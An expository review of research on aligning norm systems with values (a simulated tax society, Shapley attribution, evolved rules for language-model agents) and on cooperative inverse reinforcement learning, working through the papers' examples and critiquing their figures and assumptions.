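The table below shows how the rules affect the average member of each group in one step from the starting distribution, assuming that everyone pays.

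| Group | Wealth at the start | After one step, equality rules | After one step, fairness rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 23 | 13 |
| Second | 30 | 38 | 54 |
| Middle | 50 | 51 | 92 |
| Fourth | 70 | 65 | 54 |
| Richest | 90 | 76 | 44 |

Under the equality rules, everyone pays a similar rate, so the rich pay more, and everyone gets back a fairly equal share of the fund. The fairness rules instead tax the upper groups heavily, because undetected evaders collect there, and pass the money to the middle, where Montes and Sierra expect to find mostly honest agents. They also keep money from flowing to the poorest group, so that an evader who lands there stays there. With a 45% chance of detection at each step, about 99.7% of evaders get caught at least once in ten steps.

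There are only ten evaders and the poorest group has 40 places, so at least 30 of its members are honest. The rules keep these members poor too, because a member of the middle group receives 21 times as much from the fund as a member of the poorest group. The fairness score does not reflect this gap because it depends only on which groups the evaders are in. Montes and Sierra report that most law-abiding agents end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

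The equality rules have the opposite fault. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders finish as the richest individuals in the society. The Gini index barely registers it, since ten people out of 200 contribute little to the average gap. Suppose that all 190 honest agents have exactly the same wealth and that each evader has twice as much. The Gini index is then

(190 × 10 × 1) / (200² × 1.05) ≈ 0.045,

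so the society scores 0.91 for equality, which is enough to stop the search. If cheats have only 50% more than everyone else, the score is 0.95, the same as the reported optimum.

Both faults have the same cause. Each formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the value, and an optimiser will damage anything the proxy omits if doing so raises the score. People would object to freezing the honest poor in order to punish ten cheats, but the formula doesn't count that harm, so it doesn't affect the genetic algorithm's search. The model also omits anything that would count against a tax rate of 79%. Private wealth does not grow but the common fund does, so a higher tax makes this society richer, and no agent ever works less because of it.

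Montes and Sierra do not expect the designer to get the formulas right at the first attempt. They offer two tools for inspecting the best-scoring norms, after which the designer can change the norms or the formulas and search again. Keynote slides published by the conference organiser INSTICC (2025) present the method as the same loop. This is sensible engineering, but the search ends when the designer is satisfied with the results, so the designer has to notice problems such as the 30 honest agents who are very poor.

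### Dividing the credit among norms

One of the tools measures how much each norm contributes to the score. A norm's effect depends on the other norms, since a fine does nothing if nobody detects evasion. Montes and Sierra therefore use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. A norm's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that norm is added, taken over all the orders in which the norms could be added one at a time.

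Suppose that detection alone raises the score by 0.2, a fine alone by nothing, and the two together by 0.6. If detection arrives first, it gets 0.2 and the fine gets 0.4. If the fine arrives first, it gets 0 and detection gets 0.6. The averages are 0.4 for detection and 0.2 for the fine. In general, for norm i,

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|N′|! · (|N| − |N′| − 1)! / |N|!] · (Algn(N′ ∪ {nᵢ}, v) − Algn(N′, v)),

where the sum runs over every set N′ of the other norms, and |N| is the number of norms in the full system.

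Calculating a norm's Shapley value requires defining what it means for the norm to be absent, because a tax society without any tax rates is undefined. Montes and Sierra replace the numbers of an absent norm with those of a do-nothing baseline, under which the society never leaves its starting state. In the tax society, this baseline sets taxes, detection and fines to zero and divides the (empty) fund equally. They have no general method for finding such a baseline. The Shapley values should add up to the gain in alignment over the baseline.

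| Norm | For equality | For fairness | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Reported gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The sums match for equality and fairness. In the last column they differ by more than rounding can explain, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

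For fairness, redistribution matters about as much as detection and fines, which fits the odd strategy above. Taxes may still matter for the pair of values despite their zero in the last column, because a norm that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can average out to zero. Montes and Sierra found that adding a norm can lower the score under the rules for fairness and for both values.

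Wealth becomes more equal because the government hands the tax money back in equal shares. Montes and Sierra infer from the equality column that the wealth distribution shrinks as soon as the government collects the taxes. But the winning tax rates are nearly flat, and a flat tax takes the same fraction from everyone, which leaves the Gini index unchanged. With a flat tax of 27%, equal shares and no evaders, each step multiplies the Gini index by about 0.72, so it falls from 0.33 to 0.013 in ten steps. Redistribution scores only 0.03 in the column because equal shares are already part of the baseline, and the score measures only what the search gained by departing from them. The low score therefore doesn't mean that a government could keep the tax, drop the redistribution and still reduce inequality.

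### Several values at once

The other tool measures how well a normative system aligns with values it was not designed for. A set of values is compatible to degree d under a normative system if the system's alignment with each value is at least d. The largest such d is the system's lowest alignment score for any value in the set. One can search for the rules that maximize this lowest score, and the last row shows the result.

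| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness | Both (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Under the equality rules, fairness is −0.28, meaning only 36% of the evaders are in the poorest group. The fairness rules score much better on equality than the equality rules do on fairness, a side effect of taxing the upper groups so heavily. Montes and Sierra concede that the dedicated search in the last row, at 0.74, hardly improves on the 0.71 that the product achieves. The dedicated search also produces an odd society, in which agents cluster either above or below 50 units of wealth and all the evaders are in the lower cluster.

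Compatibility is based on averages over many runs, which can hide a conflict between values. If half the runs end with grades of 1 for equality and 0 for fairness, and the other half with the reverse, both averages are 0.5. The values are then compatible to degree 0.5, even though every run ends with a grade of 0 for one of them.

In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani keep every normative system that no other system beats, instead of choosing a formula for the trade-off in advance. One system beats another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The unbeaten systems are the available compromises, called the Pareto front, and the agents then vote on them. The researchers ran this in the same tax society with two values and then with five, adding the wealth of the richest group, the gains of the fourth group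 and a low tax rate for the poorest.

With two values, the rules Riad and colleagues selected score 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness. That would beat the 0.74 and 0.74 above, but the rules as printed break the model's limits. They catch 91.72% of evaders, although the maximum is 50%, and their redistribution shares add up to about 276% of the fund. The program may have rescaled these numbers before using them, but Riad and colleagues do not mention this. They also compare their result only with rules optimised for a single value, which are easy to beat on the other value. In the five-value case, the winning compromise taxes the poorest group at 71%, although a low rate for that group was one of the five goals.

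The vote is less democratic than it sounds, because each agent picks at random which norm to care about and then votes for the option with the highest number for that norm. Taken literally, this means an agent who cares about taxes votes for the highest rate on its own group. The Pareto front is still an improvement over a single optimum, because it lets people see how much fairness they would lose for each gain in equality before anyone decides.

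### Judging norms without a simulation

In a rival approach, people judge which values a norm supports, instead of simulating outcomes, and an optimiser picks the best combination from a list of candidate norms. An early version, *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), uses a function to list the values that each norm supports, and scores a set of norms by the total utility of those values.

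Serramia, Rodriguez Soto and colleagues (2023) derive the support from judgements about actions. For each value, an action has a grade α⁺ for performing it and a grade α⁻ for skipping it. Both grades lie between −1 and 1, and they never have the same sign. A norm that obliges people to perform the action promotes the value by (α⁺ − α⁻)/2, and a prohibition promotes it by the negative of that amount. A permission promotes it by a fraction of the obligation's amount, and the designer chooses the fraction. The method weights each figure by the value's importance, adds up the results for each set of norms, and finds the highest-scoring set without contradictory or redundant norms.

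In the running example, people find garbage in their way. Civility counts twice as much as timeliness, and a permission counts as much as an obligation.

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up garbage in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all garbage in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick garbage aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Each pair of norms conflicts or overlaps, so only one can be chosen, and the narrower duty to clean scores best. The broader duty would score best only if civility counted more than five times as much as timeliness.

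They also tried the method on survey answers from the 2017 European Values Study, with religion and permissiveness as the two values. The method recommends that Sweden and the Czech Republic permit both adoption by same-sex couples and divorce, and that Albania prohibit both. The calculation does not include how a ban on divorce would affect people living under it.

This is the main argument for simulation, and it is why Montes and Sierra want to check the link between norm and value against outcomes. Their results support them. The rules that maximise the lower score catch evaders 45% of the time and fine them 85%, while those that maximise the product catch 31% and fine 77%. The first set looks tougher on evaders but scores lower for fairness, 0.74 against 0.88, because the taxes and shares also differ.

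Direct judgements are also easy to get wrong without noticing. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar use the example of an airport where one norm obliges passengers to show a passport and another permits them to cross the border. They write that the passport norm supports free movement and the crossing norm supports safety. These labels look accidentally swapped, and an optimiser would use them without detecting the mistake.

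A simulation's results are useful only if it models the society accurately, and the simulated people in the tax example do not respond to taxes. A policy maker's knowledge of the field may be a better basis for judging a norm than a toy model. Some values also apply to acts themselves, and direct judgement can score an act such as lying without looking for evidence of it in the final state. Serramia and colleagues say explicitly that their scores do not weigh the consequences of actions.

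They are more critical of their own numbers, noting that degrees of support are hard to set and can bias the result, and that adding them up lets many "mediocre norms" outweigh a good one. Suppose a norm supporting the most important value is worth 4 and is incompatible with five minor norms worth 1 each. The minor norms are chosen because they total 5. In the 2017 version, every added norm raises the score, which encourages adding unnecessary norms.

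Their remedy, which they first set out in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020), replaces the numbers with rankings. It ranks norms by the most preferred values they support, then ranks sets of norms by their most preferred members, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letters. No number of minor norms can then outweigh a major one. However, a norm that offers the faintest support for the top value also beats any number of norms that strongly support the second. Adding labels for degrees of support, as they suggest, would reduce this problem but bring back some of the difficulty of grading.

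### Simulated citizens who respond, and rules in plain language

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to fill some of the gaps in the tax society. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers adapt to their taxes while another language model searches for better tax rates. The schedule this model found raised social welfare by 93% over the existing US rates. A schedule in the style of the economist Emmanuel Saez, which the researchers found by trying different rates and keeping the best, raised it by 114%. *TaxAgent* (2025), by contrast, reports that the language model's taxes did better than Saez's. Which planner does better evidently depends on the simulated society, and this is a reason not to apply either schedule to a real one.

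Other work starts from actual policies. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024) simulates citizens who act on their needs under norms taken from Barcelona, to study how discrimination against the poor within the law affects poverty. *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (2025) addresses homelessness policy and involves local stakeholders. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies and lists scalability, adaptability and real-world applicability among the field's gaps.

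The search itself no longer needs norms with numbers in them. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolve written rules. Six language-model agents in two teams gather materials on a small grid, and every ten turns an overseer eliminates the one that has contributed least. Another language model rewrites the rules, and the search keeps the versions with the highest score:

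S = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, or 0 if that is negative.

Out of a possible 0.6, rules telling the agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt scored 0.332, and the evolved rules scored 0.556. The top evolved rule is to deposit needed resources immediately. Agents spent 62.2% of their actions on messages and other social acts under the helpful, harmless and honest rules, compared with 0.9% under the evolved rules.

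The evolved rules scored higher than the human-written ones under all 27 combinations of weights that Kumar and colleagues tried, but changing the weights cannot show what the score leaves out. The overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival is fixed at a third for any society that avoids killing its own members. Neither set of rules led to any conflict, so the entire difference between their scores, 0.249 and 0.556, comes from productivity. None of the seven evolved rules mentions honesty, which the score does not reward. Because the rules are in English, a reader can spot this omission, which is much harder with twelve percentages.

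Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested what happens to evolved rules when circumstances change. In their public goods game, each of six agents receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally. The search ran at m = 1.5, where the group gains from every contribution, and it produced rules telling agents to contribute all 10 tokens and to pay a token to punish anyone who gives less. These rules scored 0.472, against 0.376 for rules that the agents themselves proposed and voted on. In 30 runs of deliberation across three games, no agent ever proposed punishment.

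At m = 0.75, every token in the pool loses a quarter of its value, so it is sensible to contribute nothing. The evolved rules still forced everyone to contribute. They scored 0.477, below both the agents' own rules (0.536) and no rules (0.513). Niranjani and colleagues suggest using a search to find the first set of rules and deliberation to amend it as conditions change.

Someone would still have to notice that the rules need amending. According to Ajmeri and colleagues, existing mechanisms for revising norms often respond only to poor compliance or poor effectiveness, not to a conflict with values. In the public goods game, even the alignment score alone would not have shown that the rules needed amending, because in the runs that varied m, the evolved rules scored nearly the same when contributing made the group richer (0.470) as when it made the group poorer (0.477).

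## Alignment as a game in which only the human knows the goal

In the tax society, the search did harm wherever the designer's formula for a value did not fully capture what the designer meant. Work on teaching goals to robots assumes that people often cannot write such a formula correctly. A person knows what she wants, at least well enough to act on it, and the robot has to learn what that is.

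A robot could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the human's reward from her behaviour and then maximise that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this plan has two flaws.

One flaw in naively optimising a reward inferred from a person's behaviour is that the robot adopts her reward as its own. What people do in the morning often reveals a desire for coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee". Dylan Hadfield-Menell described the consequence in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises the reward it infers will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee, when it should be making her coffee while she washes her face. This flaw is easy to fix by making the robot's objective always reward for the human, so that learning changes only its estimate of what that reward is.

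The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach it. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol and make a few bad cups under her guidance. Standard IRL doesn't account for the person's teaching or for the robot's questions and practice.

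### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the human a second player. They call the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and Hadfield-Menell describes it as the simplest base case of a wider family, the assistance games. A CIRL game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
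- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters θ. The true θ never changes during the game.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions, if the parameter is θ.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability distribution from which chance draws the starting state and θ.
- γ is the discount factor.

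The game begins when s₀ and θ are drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both observe the state and choose their actions. They then see each other's actions and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and T determines the next state. In some later versions they take turns, so the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own.

The robot cannot work out θ from the reward, because it never observes the reward. The reward is the robot's score in the game, but under the definition, the robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions so far.

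The most important feature is that one reward function serves both players. Nothing in the tuple tells the human to teach or the robot to learn. She has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot earns her more reward, and the robot has a reason to learn because her reward is also its own payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. An artificial agent need not have any such desires. In their view, misalignment in AI comes entirely from the gap in information, since anyone who could state the right reward function could simply program it in. (That leaves aside whether the programming works as intended.)

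A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. An optimal pair has the highest expected value over starting states and θ drawn from P₀. Alignment is thus a property of the person and the robot together. In another interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell called the game a definition of how the two can be rational as one system, and said that judging a system's performance makes no sense without asking how people instructed it.

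In game theory, a best response is a policy that does best for one player while the other player's policy stays fixed. If each policy is a best response to the other, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. An optimal pair is always an equilibrium, because if either player could do better by changing policy alone, the shared reward would rise and the pair would not be optimal. But some equilibria are not optimal, which causes problems later.

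### One coordinator in place of two players

Finding the best pair of policies looks hard. When several players share a reward but see different things, each may have to track what the others have seen and what they believe, including their beliefs about everyone else. These problems are called decentralised POMDPs (Dec-POMDPs), and general methods for solving them take time that grows doubly exponentially.

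A CIRL game is easier because the players see all the same things except θ, which only the human learns, once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a problem for one imaginary coordinator, a construction they take from work on decentralised control.

The coordinator sees only what both players see, so it does not know θ. At each step it gives the human a decision rule, which assigns an action to each possible θ, and she takes the action assigned to her own θ. It gives the robot a single action, because the robot has no private information.

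The coordinator is uncertain only about θ, so its problem is an ordinary single-agent POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, or 36 in the kitchen example. Any pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator policy with the same expected reward, and the players can carry out any coordinator policy without the coordinator, so solving the POMDP also finds the best pair of policies.

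One of the paper's reviews, published by NIPS (2016), called the proof "either wrong or not clear enough". The reviewer objected that the robot cannot simulate a coordinator whose instructions include a rule for the human. But the robot can work out the whole instruction, perform its own half, and use the other half to interpret what the human does. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives a fuller version of the proof along these lines.

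The reduction also means that the robot doesn't have to remember the full history. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, and because the world state is visible here, the robot only needs a belief about θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the state and its belief, and the human's action depends on the state, the robot's belief and θ. The human can keep track of the robot's belief because she has seen everything the robot has seen.

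How that belief changes depends on her whole decision rule as well as on the action she takes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a kitchen in which she wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both need bread. Suppose her rule is "bread if I want a sandwich, tomatoes if I want soup". When she reaches for the bread, the robot keeps only the values of θ for which the rule selects bread, and its belief that she wants a sandwich rises to 1. If her rule were "bread first in either case", the same action would leave the belief unchanged. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence on the entire human policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

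The drawback of the reduction is the number of instructions the coordinator has to consider. Each instruction pairs one of |Aᴴ| raised to the power |Θ| possible decision rules with one of the robot's |Aᴿ| actions. In the kitchen example from Malik and colleagues, each player can prepare bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. Two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 possible instructions per step, and ten recipes would give 4¹⁰ × 4, or more than four million. Faster methods, including one by Malik and colleagues, now avoid listing the rules. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant for a Minecraft building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

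### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smaller game to show that doing a task well can differ from teaching it well. The game is a form of apprenticeship in which the human acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone.

She can make two items: two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot can then make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The reward for p paperclips and q staples is

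θp + (1 − θ)q,

so θ is the weight on paperclips. The robot starts with a uniform belief over the values from 0 to 1, and there is no discounting.

The robot's turn is simpler to analyse. It will learn nothing more, so it should choose whatever has the highest expected reward. The reward is linear in θ, so the expected reward of p paperclips and q staples is the reward at the mean of the robot's belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a theorem about apprenticeship games in general that the robot should act as if θ were equal to its mean, but this relies on the reward being linear. In the kitchen, soup and salad have no mean, so the robot would have to average the rewards themselves.

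Now suppose that she gives an expert demonstration, which means that she does what is best on her own turn and ignores what the robot learns from it. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three options are worth the same, and the example has her make one of each. A robot that expects this behaviour should respond as follows:

- After two staples, θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so it makes 90 staples.
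- After two paperclips, the mean is 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips.
- After one of each, θ must be 0.5. Fifty of each are worth 50 and 90 of either kind are worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

A robot running IRL would do this, and it is the best response to an expert demonstrator. In the lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) considers what she should do if she knows the robot will respond this way, using the case of θ = 0.49, where she likes staples very slightly more.

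| She makes | Worth to her now, at θ = 0.49 | The robot then makes | Total for any θ | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

The expert choice is for the human to make two staples. If she makes one paperclip and one staple instead, she loses 0.02 in reward on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's.

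The column of totals shows when this is worthwhile. Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as making two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert demonstrator does so at only one value of θ.

This proves the paper's theorem on expert demonstrations: there are apprenticeship games in which the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is not an expert demonstration. With πᴱ for the expert's policy and br for "best response to",

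br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

The theorem shows only that such games exist, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from it that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption an IRL system relies on.

At θ = 0.49, she does better by giving the robot a false belief. It concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is what she wants. A robot that knew her new rule would conclude only that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, but the mean of that range is still 0.5, so it would still make 50 of each. Its responses to two staples and to two paperclips wouldn't change either. The chain of reasoning stops there because her new rule and the robot's old responses are best responses to each other.

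Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises her total from 69 with expert demonstrations to about 69.27, an improvement of 0.4%. Only people who are nearly indifferent between the two products gain anything, and none of them gains more than 5. Little further improvement was possible, since a robot that could see θ directly would bring the average to about 69.28. The example is good evidence that the two kinds of behaviour differ, but not that the difference is large.

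The robot learns only which of three ranges contains θ, but with three actions to choose from, it could use little more than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end their paper by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". An optimal pair in their game guarantees only that the robot learns about θ to the extent that learning increases the reward. Hadfield-Menell described this as an advantage on the AXRP podcast, because a robot that designs computer chips will then ask about chips and not about the rest of someone's life.

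One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the result depends on giving the two players different actions. In this example it does. If the human, like the robot, could make 90 of one kind or 50 of each, her best choice for herself would also be what she wanted the robot to do next, and the robot could copy it. The best action for teaching differs from her best action for herself here because the demonstration is a different problem from the one the robot will face. The two problems can differ in the available actions or in the starting point.

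### The grid simulation

The paper's experiment, a 2016 computer simulation with no human participants, uses a different starting point. A simulated human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, starting from the middle. The program then puts the robot at a random place on the grid and leaves it in control for the second half.

The reward at each place is a weighted sum of features. Each feature measures closeness to one point on the map, and both players know where these points are. The weights, which make up θ, lie between −1 and 1, so being close to a point can raise or lower the reward. The robot infers the weights with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that looks for a reward under which a noisy expert would, on average, collect the same total of each feature as the path the robot saw.

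Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert collects as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The teacher chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

φ(τ) lists the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the path's reward. φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ, and the second term penalizes straying from them. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be clear. The formula is a shortcut, because calculating the true best response would take too long.

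In the paper's illustration, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is but little else. The teacher visits both, so a robot that later starts near the lesser area knows that this area also has high reward.

The experiment tested both policies on 500 random sets of weights, with 3 features and again with 10. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Another was the distance between the inferred and true rewards. The thesis gives the averages, and lower is better on every measure.

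| | Regret, 3 features | Regret, 10 features | Reward error, 3 features | Reward error, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Teaching | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

Teaching removes 98% of the regret with 3 features and 73% with 10. This effect is far bigger than in the office example, which suggests that the 0.4% there is due more to that example's numbers than to teaching itself. With 10 features, the robot's estimate of the rewards is nearly as wrong after teaching as after an expert demonstration (13.3 against 15.3), yet its regret is almost three quarters lower. Presumably most of the remaining errors concern places that the robot has no reason to visit.

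A follow-up varied β, the parameter in the Boltzmann formula that sets how close to optimal the robot expects the demonstration to be. The teacher's regret was lowest at intermediate values. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and if it expects perfection, the teacher can't show it which of the many rewards that share the same best path is the right one.

Some of the gap between teacher and expert may come from the set-up. Another reviewer asked if the expert gave only one demonstration, and if that could explain the result. It might, because experts starting from several places would probably have revealed the lesser area too. The simulated teacher also knows which algorithm the robot uses and what the robot will expect to see, which few real users know. The first reviewer wanted an experiment with real data, but the paper doesn't include one.

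### What the definition takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell said in the Future of Life Institute interview that the game uses the simplest possible assumptions and is not an accurate model of the world. Four of these assumptions matter most.

The game has one human. The paper mentions a group of humans with competing objectives as an extension, which raises the question of whose θ should count.

The game assumes that the human has a fixed θ and knows it from the start. When AXRP's host asked how realistic this is, Hadfield-Menell offered two readings of θ. It can stand for her welfare, meaning what she would want overall, which may well be fixed, but she is unlikely to know it. It can also stand for how she feels on a given day. The usual models of behaviour are then more reasonable, but the assumption that θ never changes is "just wrong". Neither reading makes θ both fixed and known. A visitor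 from a place without tea or coffee, for example, has to try both to learn which she prefers, and a robot that treats her first choice as a settled preference may keep making the wrong drink. Hadfield-Menell has worked on a later variant in which the person discovers her own tastes as she goes.

The two players also share a prior, P₀. One reviewer found it strange that a person should need a probability distribution over her own goals, and suggested reading P₀ as the robot's initial belief. That reading works for the robot's side of the game, but the human still has to know what the robot believes to predict what her actions will teach it.

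A prior that leaves out the truth does much more damage than one that is somewhat off, because evidence can correct only the second. In the office, more stationery is better under every θ between 0 and 1. No value describes someone who already has too many paperclips and staples, so the robot will make at least 90 more whatever she does. Hadfield-Menell considers such missing features a main source of failure in practice, and gives the example of a social network that can measure how much people use it but not how much they regret it.

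The optimal pair is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before she learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players to do this is "clearly infeasible in reality". Without an agreement, the players may settle on a worse pair, and Hadfield-Menell proves in the thesis that some equilibria are suboptimal.

The office has such an equilibrium. Suppose the robot reads the demonstration backwards, making 90 paperclips when it sees two staples and 90 staples when it sees two paperclips. Someone who wants staples should then make two paperclips, and if people do that, the robot is right to read them backwards. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The average total is about 68.28, only 1 less than with the best pair of strategies, so the arrangement works well if both players follow it. But if a person who cares only about staples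 follows the ordinary rule while the robot follows the backward one, she gets 2 staples and 90 useless paperclips, for a total of 2 instead of 92.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human and assistant learn their policies separately through repeated play. Its algorithms bring their total reward close to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would give fast randomised algorithms for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe are hard. The human also has to follow a learning algorithm, so the result replaces the assumption that the players agree on their policies with an assumption about how she learns.

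## A human who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught

The optimal pair of policies in an assistance game requires a human who never errs and who has coordinated with the robot in advance. Fisac and colleagues try to avoid both requirements with a model in which the human makes mistakes and has not coordinated with the robot. She does know that the robot is learning from her, and the robot takes this into account when it interprets her actions.

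### Teachers and learners who reason about each other

The model comes from cognitive science. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, studied how people teach by example. A teacher knows the correct hypothesis h and chooses data d to show a learner. She prefers data that would lead the learner to believe h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so one rescales the results to add up to 1. The number α sets how strongly she favours the most helpful data, and Shafto and colleagues keep it at 1. The learner applies Bayes' rule, knowing that a helpful teacher chose the data:

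P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random among true examples, work out what a learner should infer from her, then work out what a teacher should show that learner, and repeat until nothing changes. The result is a fixed point, a pair of strategies that each follow from the other.

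Suppose a teacher wants to convey "soup" or "salad" by pointing at one ingredient, and the learner starts by giving each meal a probability of 0.5. Tomatoes belong in both meals and spinach only in salad. If the teacher picks at random among the right ingredients, she always points at tomatoes for soup and does so half the time for salad. A learner who sees her point at tomatoes therefore gives soup a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and salad a probability of 1/3. Spinach would make the learner certain of salad. A teacher who anticipates this chooses each ingredient in proportion to the probability the learner would then give the intended meal. To convey salad, she points at tomatoes with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4.

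| Round | Chance that a teacher with salad in mind points at tomatoes | Learner's belief in soup after tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 20/21 |

In the limit, the learner takes tomatoes to mean soup, even though they are equally part of a salad, because it reasons that someone who meant salad would have pointed at the spinach.

Shafto and colleagues tested whether people reason like this. In one experiment, 18 students saw a rectangle and chose points, labelled as inside or outside, to help someone else guess where it was. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were close to the boundary. Random choice would have spread the points evenly. Other students had to guess the rectangle. When given two inside points that a teacher had supposedly chosen, they drew rectangles with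 those points near the corners, whereas students who had picked the points themselves did not.

The fit was not perfect, because when learners saw one inside point and one outside point, only those who had first played the teacher put the inside point near a corner. In another experiment, people generalised less widely from the same examples of line lengths if they believed a teacher had selected the examples. So people seem to adjust their inferences when there is a teacher, at least when an experimenter tells them there is one.

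### A cook who wants dinner

The teacher in these experiments cares only about the learner's understanding, but the human in the kitchen wants a meal. Fisac and colleagues therefore make one critical change by having the human care about the team's performance, and about the robot's beliefs only as far as they affect that performance.

Raising the learner's belief to the power α is the same as applying the Boltzmann formula with the logarithm of that belief as the value of each choice. Fisac and colleagues keep the formula but replace the logarithm with the reward the team can expect. The human then teaches only when doing so raises that expected reward. If both recipes need sliced bread and there is plenty of time, she may as well slice the bread, even though this doesn't show the robot which recipe she wants.

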